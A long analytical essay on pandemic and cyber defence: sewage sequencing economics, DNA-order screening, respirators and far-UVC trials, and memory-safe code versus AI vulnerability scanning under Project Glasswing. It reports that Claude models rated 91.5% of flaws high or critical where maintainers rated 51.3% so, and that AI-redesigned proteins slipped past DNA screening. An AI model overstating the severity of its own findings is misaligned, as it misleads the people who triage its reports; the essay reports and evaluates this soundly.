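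| Dataset | Weekly reads to detect at 1% | Weekly cost to detect at 1% | Weekly cost to detect at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most favourable | 430 million | $2,800 | $38,000 |
| Middle | 1.7 billion | $5,200 | $151,000 |
| Least favourable | 260 billion | $227,000 | Over $19 million |

These differences remain after Grimm and colleagues allow for how many people were infected. They suspect that stormwater, the time sewage spends in the pipes, and laboratory methods explain some of the variation. The share also varies by virus. Kaufman puts influenza's at a tenth to a hundredth of SARS-CoV-2's, while stomach viruses such as norovirus are much easier to find in sewage. A planner can't know the cost of detecting a new pathogen without knowing roughly how much of it people shed.

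With one sample a week at the current depth of one to two billion reads, the same formula predicts detection when 0.2–0.4% of people are infected in the most favourable dataset, and about 1–2% in the middle one. Detection at 0.1% at the most favourable site would take about 4.3 billion reads a week. Sequencing them would cost roughly $4,000 a week at the list price Kaufman quotes, about $900 per billion pairs of reads. The Nucleic Acid Observatory says the price has fallen to an eighth of its estimate from two years earlier.

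For a whole network, Kaufman thinks about $10 million a year might be enough to detect a new pathogen before one person in 1,000 has caught it, though he stresses the uncertainty. That sum is a small fraction of BioWatch's budget. An earlier estimate was $1.5 million a year to detect an engineered virus before 0.2% of people had caught it. Kaufman (writing as jefftk, 2024) notes in *Sample Prevalence vs Global Prevalence* that the 0.2% refers only to people whose sewage the system monitors. If an outbreak starts somewhere else, many more people may have caught the virus before the system detects it.

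Laboratories can make detection much cheaper by targeting a list of chosen viruses with molecular probes, which capture the viruses' genetic material before sequencing. Grimm and colleagues found that a commercial set of probes for about 40 respiratory viruses cut the cost of detecting SARS-CoV-2 at 0.01% by a factor of 24 to 29. But the probes may make the system worse at finding a virus they weren't designed for. A network could process some samples with probes and some without, splitting its budget between targeted and broad detection.

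Nasal swabs give a much stronger signal than sewage. If 1% of people caught SARS-CoV-2 in the past week, Kaufman estimates that about one read in 5,000 from a pool of 200 swabs would come from the virus, compared with one in ten million from sewage. But the pool has to include an infected person. If only 0.1% of people are infected, 200 swabs have an 18% chance of including one of them, and it would take about 3,000 swabs to raise the chance to 95%. His staff collect 30 swabs an hour, so collecting that many would take 100 hours.

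### What the pilots have found

The main American network is CASPER, the Coalition for Agnostic Sequencing of Pathogens from Environmental Reservoirs. Its first large data release covers 1,206 samples collected from 27 sites between December 2023 and December 2025, according to *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026). Lungfish (2026) samples and sequences wastewater from 30 sites in 11 states every week. The group passes its results to health departments and publishes some on dashboards.

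SecureBio (2026) reported in March that CASPER had found measles 21 times. The first detection came from a single case in an area of more than a million people. The network had also found mumps, including a vaccine strain that the United States doesn't use, at a site downstream of an international airport. The strain probably came from a traveller who had recently been vaccinated abroad. SecureBio's separate programme in Boston had collected over 16,000 swabs and found a wide range of cold and flu viruses.

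One measles case in a million people is far fewer than the system should be able to detect, based on the arithmetic above. The likely explanation is that measles is on the list, so a few exactly matching reads are enough to identify it. Software may need a hundred or more reads to detect the spread of an unlisted virus with confidence. The measles results are good evidence that the network is sensitive, but little evidence of how well it would detect a new pathogen. SecureBio also points out that nobody has checked how many measles cases the network missed.

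Sewage sequencing agrees only moderately with older methods. In a study of 78 weekly sewage samples, sequencing counts for SARS-CoV-2 explained less than half of the variation in measurements from a more precise version of PCR, according to a PREreview assessment. But the study also detected H5N1 bird flu in the spring of 2024, which is an encouraging sign that sequencing can find pathogens nobody was testing for.

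Getting results to someone who can use them has been the slowest part of the system. CASPER's fastest time from taking a sample to notifying a health department is seven days. SecureBio thinks it could reduce this to five, and eventually to three with a lot more money. Flagged reads were also accumulating faster than analysts could check them. AI models now handle the clear cases, which has cut the analysts' work by about 80%.

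### Twenty-seven days

Snyder-Beattie's target for detection is at least a month's warning before most of the world is infected. If infections double every $d$ days, the time from detection at a fraction $c$ of the population until half have been infected is

$$t=d\,\log_2\frac{0.5}{c}.$$

With a doubling time of three days and detection at 0.1%, this is about nine doublings, or $3\times\log_2 500 \approx 27$ days. A simple model in which growth slows as more people catch the virus gives 30 days.

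But the time is counted from when somebody takes the sample, and authorities can't act until they have the result. So the table subtracts seven days, CASPER's shortest time from sample to result.

| Share infected when the sample is taken | Days until half are infected | Days left after a seven-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 27 | 20 |
| 0.01% | 37 | 30 |

To give a full month's notice, the system would have to find the pathogen when only about 0.01% of people had caught it. Each tenfold increase in sequencing gains ten days. Cutting the wait from seven days to three gains four, as much as sequencing two and a half times as many reads, so at a site that already sequences heavily, faster couriers and laboratories may be the better purchase. (The world as a whole might have longer than this if the pathogen reached a monitored city early, and less time if it spread first in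 places with no monitoring.)

In the weeks that remain, authorities would first need to work out what they had found. Scientists could assemble more of the genome from the reads and quite quickly design a PCR test specific to the pathogen. PCR requires a known target, but SecureBio regards it as unmatched for rapidly expanding testing once there is one. Doctors could then find out who was infected and whether they were ill.

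They could also slow the spread, if they had prepared. Twenty days is long enough to hand out respirators from a stockpile, ask most people to stay at home and improve the air in important buildings, but far too short for a vaccine, even at the speed Moderna managed in 2020. Suppose restrictions begin on day 7 and lengthen the doubling time from three days to six. Half the population would then have been infected after another 40 days instead of 20. The same warning would be worth much less without respirators or plans for staying at home.

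Testing sewage can give a useful warning when a response is ready, as Israel showed in 2013. Its monitoring programme found poliovirus in sewage from the town of Rahat, and the government began a mass vaccination campaign before any child had been paralysed. But the programme tested specifically for polio, and the vaccine had existed for decades.

### Screening DNA orders

Companies that sell synthetic DNA face a similar choice, but they have a chance to stop an attack before it starts. Many compare each order with the sequences of listed pathogens and toxins, and staff review any close match. This works well against exact or slightly altered copies, but less well against proteins that do the same thing with a very different sequence. AI tools for protein design have made such proteins easier to create.

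In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in the journal *Science* that screening tools that reliably caught natural proteins of concern missed some versions that AI had redesigned. Some tools did much worse than others. After the developers updated their software, the tools caught the great majority of the versions that seemed most likely to work, but still missed a few. The team used computer predictions to judge which versions would work, so nobody knows how dangerous the missed ones were.

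Snyder-Beattie expects detection to favour the defender in the long run, because AI that can redesign a pathogen to escape screening should be at least as good at recognising the result. The study partly supports this, since the update closed most of the gap. But the developers made the update only because researchers had looked for the weakness and told them about it, and it protects only the companies that install it. Kaufman says that dozens of companies sell synthetic DNA and many of them don't screen adequately.

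A broader approach is to screen by predicted function. Software would translate the ordered DNA into a protein, predict the protein's shape and what it would do in the body, and flag the order if the protein resembled something harmful in those respects. It could then flag an order even if the sequence resembled nothing on the list.

Screening by function would still require a list, but of harmful functions instead of harmful sequences. That list should be shorter and harder to get around, because changing a protein's sequence is easier than finding a new way for a protein to cause harm. Screening by function would still miss a protein that does harm in a way nobody has described. It could also raise many false alarms, because harmless proteins often have a similar shape to dangerous ones, as the harmless bacteria that BioWatch detected had similar DNA to the one that causes tularemia. Companies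 would have to pay experts to review the flagged orders, and customers with legitimate orders would have to wait.

### What sequencing can miss

Sewage sequencing is most useful against an infection that spreads silently, because it doesn't depend on anyone feeling ill. HIV spread for decades before doctors noticed it, and Kaufman worries about a virus that behaves like HIV but spreads faster, perhaps through the air. But an alarm about a silent infection is harder to confirm, because there are no unusual patients to examine. If the infection also grows slowly, ordinary variation between samples can hide the growth for a long time. Some pathogens may hardly appear in sewage or in the nose. SecureBio has started to study whether the blood supply is another place to detect them.

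Sequencing may miss a purified toxin, which can kill without any DNA or RNA present. BioWatch's PCR tests would have the same problem. Screening DNA orders helps a little because a company can recognise the gene for a toxin, but somebody can also obtain a toxin without ordering a gene.

Sequencing is also too slow for an attack that exposes all its victims at once. If somebody released anthrax over a city, people would need antibiotics within days, and there would be no growing epidemic to detect because anthrax doesn't spread from person to person. BioWatch, which takes 12 to 36 hours, suits that kind of attack much better than CASPER, which takes seven days. A planner who replaced BioWatch with sewage sequencing would gain protection against unlisted epidemics but lose whatever protection BioWatch gives against the listed agents. Nobody has properly measured that protection, so its value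 is hard to judge.

Finally, somebody has to act on the alarm. GAO found that the number of lives BioWatch could save depended on how fast others responded, which was largely outside the department's control. A BioWatch alarm at least identifies a disease that doctors know how to treat. For an unlisted pathogen, officials would have to decide whether to close a city over an alarm that might consist of a hundred unfamiliar sequencing reads, with no patients and no treatment.

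Officials would also have good reason to suspect that an alarm was a mistake. Laboratories use engineered viruses in ordinary research, and most of the 43 finds described in the Nucleic Acid Observatory's *NAO Updates, July 2025* (2025) were contamination from a partner's laboratory. Officials could prepare by agreeing beforehand on cheap steps to take after every credible alarm, such as collecting new samples the same day and sequencing them in a different laboratory. If infections double every three days, the number of people infected would grow fivefold during a week spent arguing about whether to take those steps.

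## Respirators and clean air against any airborne pathogen

People go on breathing shared air however quickly officials act on an alarm, so early detection saves few lives unless something keeps the pathogen out of their lungs. Respirators and cleaner air can both do that, even if the pathogen is unknown. The physics is sound, but how much protection people get in practice is less certain, and the best trials of cleaner air have so far been disappointing.

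### How a filter catches a particle

A respirator filter is a mat of fine fibres with gaps much wider than the particles it stops. Air bends around each fibre, but large particles have too much momentum to turn with it, so they hit the fibre and stick. Air molecules knock very small particles about until they hit a fibre too. Particles of about 0.3 micrometres are the hardest to catch because neither effect works well on them. These effects don't depend on whether the particle is a virus, a spore or a grain of salt.

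The filter is rarely the weak point. A respirator's protection factor is the ratio of particles outside it to particles inside it, so a factor of 100 means that 1% get through. If a share $L$ of the air leaks in around the edge, and the filter lets through a share $p$ of the particles in the rest, then

$$\text{protection factor}=\frac{1}{L+(1-L)\,p}.$$

With a 1% leak and a filter that lets through 0.03% of particles, a respirator's protection factor is about 97. A perfect filter would raise it only to 100, while halving the leak would raise it to about 190. Money spent on helping people find a mask that fits may therefore do more good than money spent on better filters.

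Snyder-Beattie compares the main types of mask as follows. The daily costs assume six months of use.

| Equipment | Price each | Cost per person per day | Protection factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | 5–10 cents | 5–10 cents | Under 10 |
| N95 (disposable) | 50 cents to $1 | 25–50 cents | 10–100 |
| Elastomeric respirator (reusable, half-face) | $20–80 | 10–50 cents | 100 to over 1,000 |
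| Powered respirator | $600–2,500 | $5–15 | About 10,000 |

An elastomeric respirator has a rubber-like facepiece with replaceable filters. It protects about ten times as well as an N95 and costs no more per day, because people throw an N95 away after a few days. A powered respirator uses a fan to blow filtered air into a hood or mask, so air tends to leak out instead of in. It protects far better, but few governments would buy one for every critical worker.

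These figures are for people who wear the equipment properly. Even then, the protection N95s give varies a lot between wearers, and some tests of surgical masks have found factors below 2.

### Two masks between two people

If an infected person and a healthy person both wear respirators with a factor of 100, the two reductions multiply to give a combined factor of 10,000.

This assumes that the mask filters exhaled air as well as inhaled air. Many elastomeric respirators don't, because they have a valve that lets breath out unfiltered to make them more comfortable. If the infected person's mask has such a valve, the combined factor could fall to little more than 100. A government that wants the full 10,000 has to buy models that filter in both directions and check the fit in both directions.

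Snyder-Beattie uses measles to judge whether a 10,000-fold reduction in inhaled particles is enough. He estimates that in a typical workplace, one person with measles could infect at most one other person every four minutes on average. If the risk is proportional to the number of particles inhaled, the masks would increase that time to 40,000 minutes, or about 83 eight-hour shifts. An engineered disease might spread more easily than measles, but the amount of fluid people breathe out limits how much more easily.

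### What a stockpile would cost

Snyder-Beattie cites estimates that 12 to 45 million Americans would have to leave home to keep power, water and hospitals running. Buying 40 million respirators at $50 each would cost $2 billion. Manufacturers typically recommend a shelf life of about five years, though Snyder-Beattie thinks respirators can last more than ten. Over five to ten years, the stockpile would cost $200–400 million a year, less than the United States spent each year on anthrax and smallpox products between 2015 and 2021.

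His own target is cheaper, at under $500 million for 30 million respirators, or less than $17 each. He lists the current price as $20–80, so the target depends on a large discount. It may be achievable, since some manufacturers outside the United States claim to make these masks for under $5, but someone would need to check that the cheap ones fit and filter as well as the more expensive ones.

The 2.7 million respirators that US departments bought in 2023 and 2024 fall far short of either number, and there seems to be no public record of a later federal purchase on that scale. A survey about 20 years ago found that over 2 million American workers had elastomeric respirators at work, which would slightly reduce the shortfall.

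Buying the masks also leaves much of the work undone. Workers need the right size and some practice, and the masks must be stored close enough to reach them within a day, even though every region may want them at once. Even a large stockpile would miss Snyder-Beattie's target if delivery took two weeks.

Staff at Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit that promotes these defences, complain in their rebuilding.tech paper that none of the US government's advanced research and development programmes covers respirators, air filtration or germicidal light. If they are right, better designs may arrive slowly even if the government buys more of the current ones.

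### How much clean air a room needs

Cleaning the air protects people without asking them to wear anything. Suppose an infected person breathes out $G$ infectious particles an hour into a room of volume $V$, and the air mixes evenly. Ventilation, settling and the natural death of the pathogen remove particles at a rate $\lambda$ per hour. The concentration $C$ then changes according to

$$\frac{dC}{dt}=\frac{G}{V}-\lambda C,$$

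and it settles at $C=G/(\lambda V)$, where removal balances the supply. If a filter or lamp adds a further removal rate $\lambda_a$, the new concentration is

$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\lambda_a}$$

times the old one.

Engineers measure these rates in air changes per hour. One air change per hour means the room receives its own volume of clean air every hour. If a room has two and a device adds the equivalent of 18 more, the concentration falls to 2/20, or a tenth, of its earlier level. Another tenfold cut would take 180 more. Making a badly ventilated room ten times safer is therefore much easier than matching the protection of a good respirator.

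The formula leaves out close contact. Someone talking face to face with an infected person inhales their breath before it mixes with the room air, so a filter in the corner offers little protection.

### Light that kills what it reaches

Ultraviolet light can also clean the air without moving it, because it damages pathogens as they float past. Conventional germicidal lamps can burn skin and eyes, so installers keep the light above head height or inside a box. Far-UVC light has a shorter wavelength, usually 222 nanometres, and the outermost layers of skin and eyes absorb most of it. Far-UVC lamps can therefore shine on the whole room while people are in it.

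Far-UVC light has performed very well in laboratory tests. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which the light inactivated airborne bacteria as fast as 35–184 air changes an hour would remove them. In a room that already has two air changes an hour, the formula predicts that adding the light would reduce the number of live bacteria in the air by a factor of 18 to 93.

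Far-UVC has also worked in a room in ordinary use. Buonanno, Kleiman and colleagues (2024) found in *222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus* that four ceiling lamps greatly reduced the amount of infectious mouse virus in the air of a room where staff cleaned mouse cages. Earlier tests suggest that this virus withstands the light at least as well as influenza and coronaviruses do, so the lamps should work on those too. Far-UVC is a less general defence than filtration, because a filter works the same way on every particle of a given size, whereas light has to damage the organism, and some organisms are tougher than others. It probably works to some degree against any airborne pathogen, but planners can't know how well it works against a particular one until somebody tests it.

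### The care-home trials

Care homes are a good place to test whether cleaner air prevents disease, because residents spend most of their time indoors and often catch respiratory infections. In *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025) fitted conventional ultraviolet devices in the corridors, lobbies and dining rooms of four Australian homes. They divided the shared space in each home into two matching zones and chose at random which would have its devices on first. After six weeks and a two-week gap, they switched to running the devices in the other zone.

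Over seven such cycles, staff recorded 227 infections with the devices on and 248 with them off. The infection rate with the devices on was 0.91 times the rate with them off (plausible range 0.77 to 1.09), so the trial did not show that the devices reduced infections.

The researchers also compared the running totals of infections over the whole 110 weeks. By that measure the devices prevented 12.2% of infections, a statistically significant result, and Shoubridge and colleagues conclude that the devices reduced the total. That conclusion is too strong, because they added the analysis after extending the trial, and a running total carries any early difference forward, even one that arose by chance. They corrected for some of this, but the result is better treated as a reason for another trial.

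A small effect is about what one should expect if residents caught most of their infections somewhere else. Let $s$ be the share of infections that people catch from the shared air of the treated rooms, and suppose the device cuts that risk by a factor $F$. The remaining risk is

$$1-s\left(1-\frac{1}{F}\right).$$

If $s$ is 10% and $F$ is 10, this equals 0.91, the same as the trial's main result. Nobody measured $s$, so the match doesn't prove that these values are right, but the calculation shows that a device could clean the air very well and still prevent few infections. A stronger device would hardly help, because even perfectly clean air in those rooms would lower the total only to 0.90.

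The value of $s$ was probably small. The Australian trial left out bedrooms, and residents and staff moved freely between the zones. Residents of the three Canadian homes in another trial spend only about three to four hours a day in the treated areas, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)*. Carers also have to touch residents and lean close to them.

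A larger English trial used filters instead of light and put them in bedrooms as well as shared rooms. In *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes*, Hay, Brierley and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned homes to receive portable filters or carry on as usual. They analysed 1,158 residents in 91 homes and found no clear difference in infections. The infection rate with filters was 0.92 times the rate without (plausible range 0.64 to 1.33). The trial was large enough to detect a halving of infections but could have missed a reduction of a quarter.

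The filters were probably too weak. In a manufacturer's test mentioned in the trial's paper, a filter removed over 99% of virus particles from a room-sized chamber in 20 minutes, which takes roughly 14 air changes an hour. CIDRAP News' *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?* reports that the air-quality scientists Joseph Allen and Linsey Marr estimated that the filters in the trial provided only one or two. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends five. In a room that already had two air changes an hour, the filters would have cut the concentration of airborne virus by a third to a half. If half of all infections came from shared air, that would prevent about 17–25% of all infections, an effect this trial could easily have missed.

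Allen and Marr also suspect that many filters were off, but the evidence for this is weaker. Staff reported that the bedroom filters were in use on a median of 97% of days, though nobody visited to check, and a filter that was on when staff looked may not have run all day. One resident would switch off the nearest filter to save electricity.

Hay and colleagues ran the filters on quiet settings because residents had to live with the noise and draught, and they doubt that homes would have accepted more or stronger units. So the trial shows little about what well-cleaned air can do, but quite a lot about what a care home will tolerate in an ordinary winter. People might accept a noisy fan during a deadly epidemic. Far-UVC lamps could avoid the problem because they are silent and create no draught.

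The first results for far-UVC in care homes are striking but hard to believe. Kristensen and colleagues compared ten Danish homes without lamps to one with lamps in its common rooms and another with lamps in both common rooms and bedrooms. After adjusting for age, the rate of hospital-treated infections was 88% lower in the home with lamps only in common rooms, but 31% lower in the home with lamps in both. The 31% reduction was compatible with no effect.

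More light should not protect people less, so something other than the lamps probably explains much of the difference. Each lamp group had only one home, and the homes were not randomly assigned, so many other differences between them could be responsible. The home with the best result cleaned its common rooms daily, while the other home with lamps cleaned them weekly. The trial also counted urinary infections, which often come from bacteria that patients already carry and lamps cannot reach. At least one researcher is affiliated with the lamps' manufacturer. The team calls the results preliminary and wants a randomised trial.

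Two trials may soon provide better evidence. The Canadian trial randomly assigned parts of each home to far-UVC lamps or identical-looking lamps that emit only visible light. Its protocol, *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)*, describes the clinical benefit of far-UVC as unproven. The researchers have finished the trial, which enrolled 550 residents, but do not seem to have published the results. A French trial, described in *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices*, put 848 devices in 12 nursing homes and secretly blocked the ultraviolet light in each home for one of two winters. It was due to end in April 2026. Because staff in both trials don't know whether a device is emitting ultraviolet light, their expectations can't bias what they report.

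### Is far-UVC safe?

Kristensen and colleagues cite studies that found far-UVC safe for skin and eyes within official exposure limits. They followed a limit of 23 millijoules per square centimetre a day. If the average light in the brightest Danish common rooms all fell on one patch of skin, that patch would reach the limit in about five hours. Installers therefore can't simply make the lamps stronger if the first ones are too weak.

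Their trial adds little evidence on safety. They used a questionnaire to ask people about harms, but dropped the answers because the data were poor. The French trial is recording inflamed eyes and reddened skin, so it should provide better evidence on the safety of ultraviolet devices in general.

Ozone is another open question. Far-UVC produces some ozone from oxygen in the air, and ozone irritates the lungs and reacts with other indoor chemicals. When the Danish team first measured ozone, the levels were too low for their instrument to detect. But most evidence comes from small rooms with nobody in them, so the team began a more thorough study in the occupied homes.

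During a lethal epidemic, these risks would matter much less than infection. They still matter because planners would have to install most of the lamps before an epidemic, and people would live under them for years without one.

### Where the protection stops

Respirators fail most easily when people take them off. Suppose two workers share a room for an eight-hour shift, wearing masks that give a combined protection factor of 10,000, and both remove them for the same half-hour lunch. That half-hour accounts for nearly all the exposure, and the average factor over the shift falls to 16. At the measles rate above, an infected worker could infect seven colleagues over one lunch. If the two workers eat in the same room at different times, so that one is always masked, the factor is about 750. Staggering lunch breaks would therefore improve protection far more than providing better masks.

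Workers who never wear a mask weaken protection to a similar degree. If one in ten goes without, the average reduction between two randomly chosen workers falls from 10,000-fold to 84-fold.

If a disease spreads only from person to person, people can sleep safely at home, away from anyone infected. But something like mirror bacteria could persist in dust and soil, so the home would need protection too. For people working outdoors, who have only their masks to protect them, Snyder-Beattie suggests stockpiling some masks with higher protection factors, or adding improvised powered hoods.

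One of his options for buildings is triethylene glycol, an industrial chemical whose vapour appears to kill airborne pathogens and to be safe to breathe. He estimates that US production could treat between one thirtieth and twice the country's building space, depending on how much vapour a room needs and how fast ventilation removes it. That range is too wide to plan around, but a few inexpensive experiments could narrow it.

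Some pathogens can infect people by routes other than the lungs. A half-face respirator leaves the eyes uncovered, and neither masks nor clean air prevent infection through food, water or wounds. Snyder-Beattie points out that wealthy countries already control water-borne disease well, while respiratory diseases still cause pandemics there. But sanitation that controls natural disease might not protect against a deliberate attack.

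His expectation that people would wear respirators properly if infection meant certain death is untested, and it applies only to people who know they are in danger. Early in an outbreak that spreads without symptoms, a worker may see no reason to keep an uncomfortable mask on for a whole shift. Later, the fear that makes people wear masks might also make them stay at home, leaving the power station without staff even if it has enough respirators.

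Even motivated people can have masks that fit badly, and they still have to take them off to eat. Planners could test some of this without an epidemic. A power station could run for a week with its staff in respirators while observers measured how much the masks leaked, counted how often people took them off, and noted which jobs staff could no longer do. This would show how much protection willing people can achieve, though it would not reproduce the fear of a real outbreak.

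## Removing classes of software flaw or patching flaws one by one

Memory-safe programming languages, like respirators, are a threat-agnostic defence, because they rule out a whole class of flaws before anyone discovers them. The threat-specific alternative is to find and patch each flaw. AI has made flaws much easier to find, and it may also be making it much easier to rewrite old programs in safer languages.

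### A name that doesn't fit

Suppose a program sets aside eight spaces in memory for a customer's name, and the next few spaces hold the account balance. C, the language in which most operating systems are written, does not automatically check that a name fits. If the programmer forgot to add a check and somebody enters a twelve-letter name, the last four letters overwrite the balance. The program may then crash or give wrong results, and an attacker who chooses the input carefully can sometimes take control of the computer.

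Another common mistake is to keep using memory after releasing it. By then another part of the program may have stored something else there, which the first part reads or changes by accident.

Rust, a newer language, catches one of these mistakes before the program runs and the other while it is running. Each piece of memory has one owner, and the program releases the memory when it has finished with the owner. The compiler, which turns the programmer's text into a working program, checks that nothing could use the memory after that. If something could, the compiler reports an error that the programmer has to fix before the program will run. The compiler often can't know in advance how long a name will be, so it adds a check that stops the program if it tries to write past the end. An attacker might still be able to crash a Rust program this way, but the name won't overwrite the balance.

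These guarantees don't cover all Rust code. Software that controls hardware has to handle memory directly, in ways the compiler can't check, so Rust lets programmers mark a block of code as "unsafe". This permits a few risky operations inside the block and leaves the programmer responsible for getting them right. Vander Stoep (2025) estimates in *Rust in Android* that about 4% of Android's Rust code is in such blocks.

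### Android's record

Google began moving new Android code to memory-safe languages around 2019. Memory-safety flaws fell from 223 that year to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). Their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24%, according to Google, and dropped below 20% for the first time in 2025.

As a rough estimate from the same numbers, other kinds of flaw seem to have increased from about 70 in 2019 to about 115 in 2024, while the total roughly halved. If 223 memory-safety flaws were 76% of the total, Android had about 290 vulnerabilities in 2019. Google projected 36 memory-safety flaws for the whole of 2024, which implies a total of about 150. Memory safety did nothing to prevent the increase in other flaws, but Rust didn't necessarily cause it, since Android grew over those years and people may have looked harder for those flaws.

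Google says memory-safety flaws tend to be more severe than other flaws and easier to reach remotely. If so, the danger fell by more than the total number of flaws suggests.

Vander Stoep, who works on Android security at Google, also estimates how common memory-safety flaws are in each language. Google has found one potential flaw in about 5 million lines of Android's Rust code, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's older C and C++ code. He describes this as a more than 1,000-fold reduction.

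Although the estimate is based on one flaw, it could be quite wrong and Rust's advantage would still be large. If the same code contained five more flaws, Rust's density would still be over 800 times lower. For the true advantage to be only tenfold, the Rust code would have to contain about 500 flaws, of which Google had found one. That is hard to believe, even though people have had many more years to look for flaws in the C code.

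A better reason for caution is that Google measured its own product. It also made its remaining C and C++ code safer over the same period, so Rust doesn't account for all of the decline. Google does not seem to have published figures for 2026, so its data don't yet show what happens when people search Android's code with the newest AI models.

Memory safety may also cost less than planners expect. Google's programmers spend about 25% less time reviewing changes to Rust code than to C++ code, and they have to undo medium and large changes about a quarter as often. If other companies have the same experience, a memory-safe language is an unusually good investment for new software, because the savings in staff time offset part of its cost.

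### Flaws that a safe language leaves behind

Cloud companies run many customers' programs on the same machine and rely on a program called a virtual machine monitor to keep them apart. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a memory-corruption flaw in one written in a memory-safe language. The flaw was in an unsafe operation and could let a customer's program write to the host machine's memory. Mythos Preview didn't manage to turn it into a working attack, though crashing the host would be easy. As in this case, the memory flaws that remain in software written in memory-safe languages are likely to be in unsafe operations, so reviewers know where to look.

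Logic errors are a bigger gap. The program handles memory correctly but does the wrong thing, such as letting a user in without a password. Mythos Preview found a logic error in wolfSSL, a security library in billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a website is genuine. A Rust program with the same mistake would also accept the forged certificate.

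Anthropic (2026) lists the flaws from its scans of open-source software that are now public. About 95 of them have an entry in the standard international catalogue. Roughly two-thirds of these are memory errors, and more than a quarter are clearly other kinds of flaw, such as bypassed logins and weak encryption. The true share of other kinds may be higher, because Carlini's team concentrated on memory errors. The team did so partly because software tools can confirm a memory error almost perfectly, whereas deciding whether a program has broken its own rules takes judgement.

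Some attacks don't require a software flaw. At a bank that uses Mythos Preview, a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls to try to obtain a $1.5 million transfer. The bank stopped the payment with the model's help. Whatever programming language a program is written in, it can't distinguish a customer from a thief who has the customer's real password.

### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

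Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they can fix important software before attackers have similar tools. Anthropic has also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The table shows how far work on the flaws from those scans had progressed by May and November. The May figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*, and the November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard, which also counts flaws its other models found.

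| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

By November, maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them, up from 6% in May. Over those 164 days they fixed about three a day, while the models produced about 90 new candidate flaws a day. At that pace of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the flaws they already know about.

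The high share of confirmed flaws doesn't mean that over 90% of all the candidates are real, because the ones selected for review were probably among the most convincing, as Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* points out. A flaw also counts as confirmed if it had already been reported or if the maintainers don't intend to fix it, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Most of the reports maintainers have received went to them directly, without an outside check.

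Anthropic's models also overstate how serious the flaws are. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares the ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws when its detailed ledger showed only 202 as fixed, so the patching figures are approximate. He works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities.

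Severity often depends on facts outside the code. Mythos Preview rated one flaw critical because it could let an attacker control other users' work. The maintainers rated it low because the attacker would first need a privileged internal password. Maintainers who handled reports in the order of the model's ratings would spend time on flaws like this while more dangerous ones waited.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives three reasons for the low number of patches in May. Many maintainers had received their reports only recently, and the usual deadline for making a flaw public is 90 days. Some had fixed flaws without announcing it. There were also too few people to do the work, since many open-source maintainers are volunteers who already receive a flood of poor AI-written reports, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

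The first reason no longer applies. By late August, every report that maintainers had received by 22 May was past the 90-day mark. Even if each of the 629 patches had fixed one of those first 1,596 reports, about 60% of the reports would still be open, though the true figure could be somewhat lower because Anthropic later found duplicates among its reports. The main problem is therefore probably a lack of people.

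Companies that fix their own code patch flaws much faster. Mozilla shipped all 271 of its Firefox fixes in a single release. Business customers of a security tool that runs on Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These companies paid staff to repair software they knew, and didn't have to persuade outsiders to act. Their flaws may also have been easier to fix than the open-source ones, but the gap is large enough to suggest that funding open-source maintainers would do more good than funding further scanning.

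Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was before most users have installed the fix. Mythos Preview has turned published fixes for Linux into working attacks in under a day, so a company that takes a month to install updates may now be exposed for almost all of that month.

### Does old code become safe?

Google advises companies to write new code in safe languages and leave most old code alone. Its reason is that people gradually find and fix the flaws in old code, so fewer remain. If a flaw lasts $\lambda$ years on average and $D_0$ is the density of flaws in new code, the density after $t$ years is

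$$D(t)=D_0\,e^{-t/\lambda}.$$

In Android and the Chromium browser, flaws last about 2.5 years on average, so five-year-old code should have about 7.4 ($e^{2}$) times fewer flaws than new code. Data from a 2022 study of open-source software put the ratio at 3.4, which implies an average lifetime of about four years. Google simulated a program that doubles in size every six years while its programmers switch to memory-safe languages over ten years. In the simulation, memory flaws fell sharply even though the total amount of unsafe code grew.

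The 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD is consistent with this. Under the formula, about 1 flaw in 700 would last that long at the slower rate, and 1 in 49,000 at the faster one. The world's software has many thousands of flaws, so a few very old ones are not surprising. The 16-year-old flaw that the model found in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, is even less surprising.

The problem is that the lifetimes come only from flaws that people eventually found. A flaw that nobody could find with the old tools would never enter the data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of flaws last 2.5 years on average and the other 10% are too subtle for people to find at all. The density after $t$ years would then be

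$$D(t)=D_0\left(0.9\,e^{-t/2.5}+0.1\right).$$

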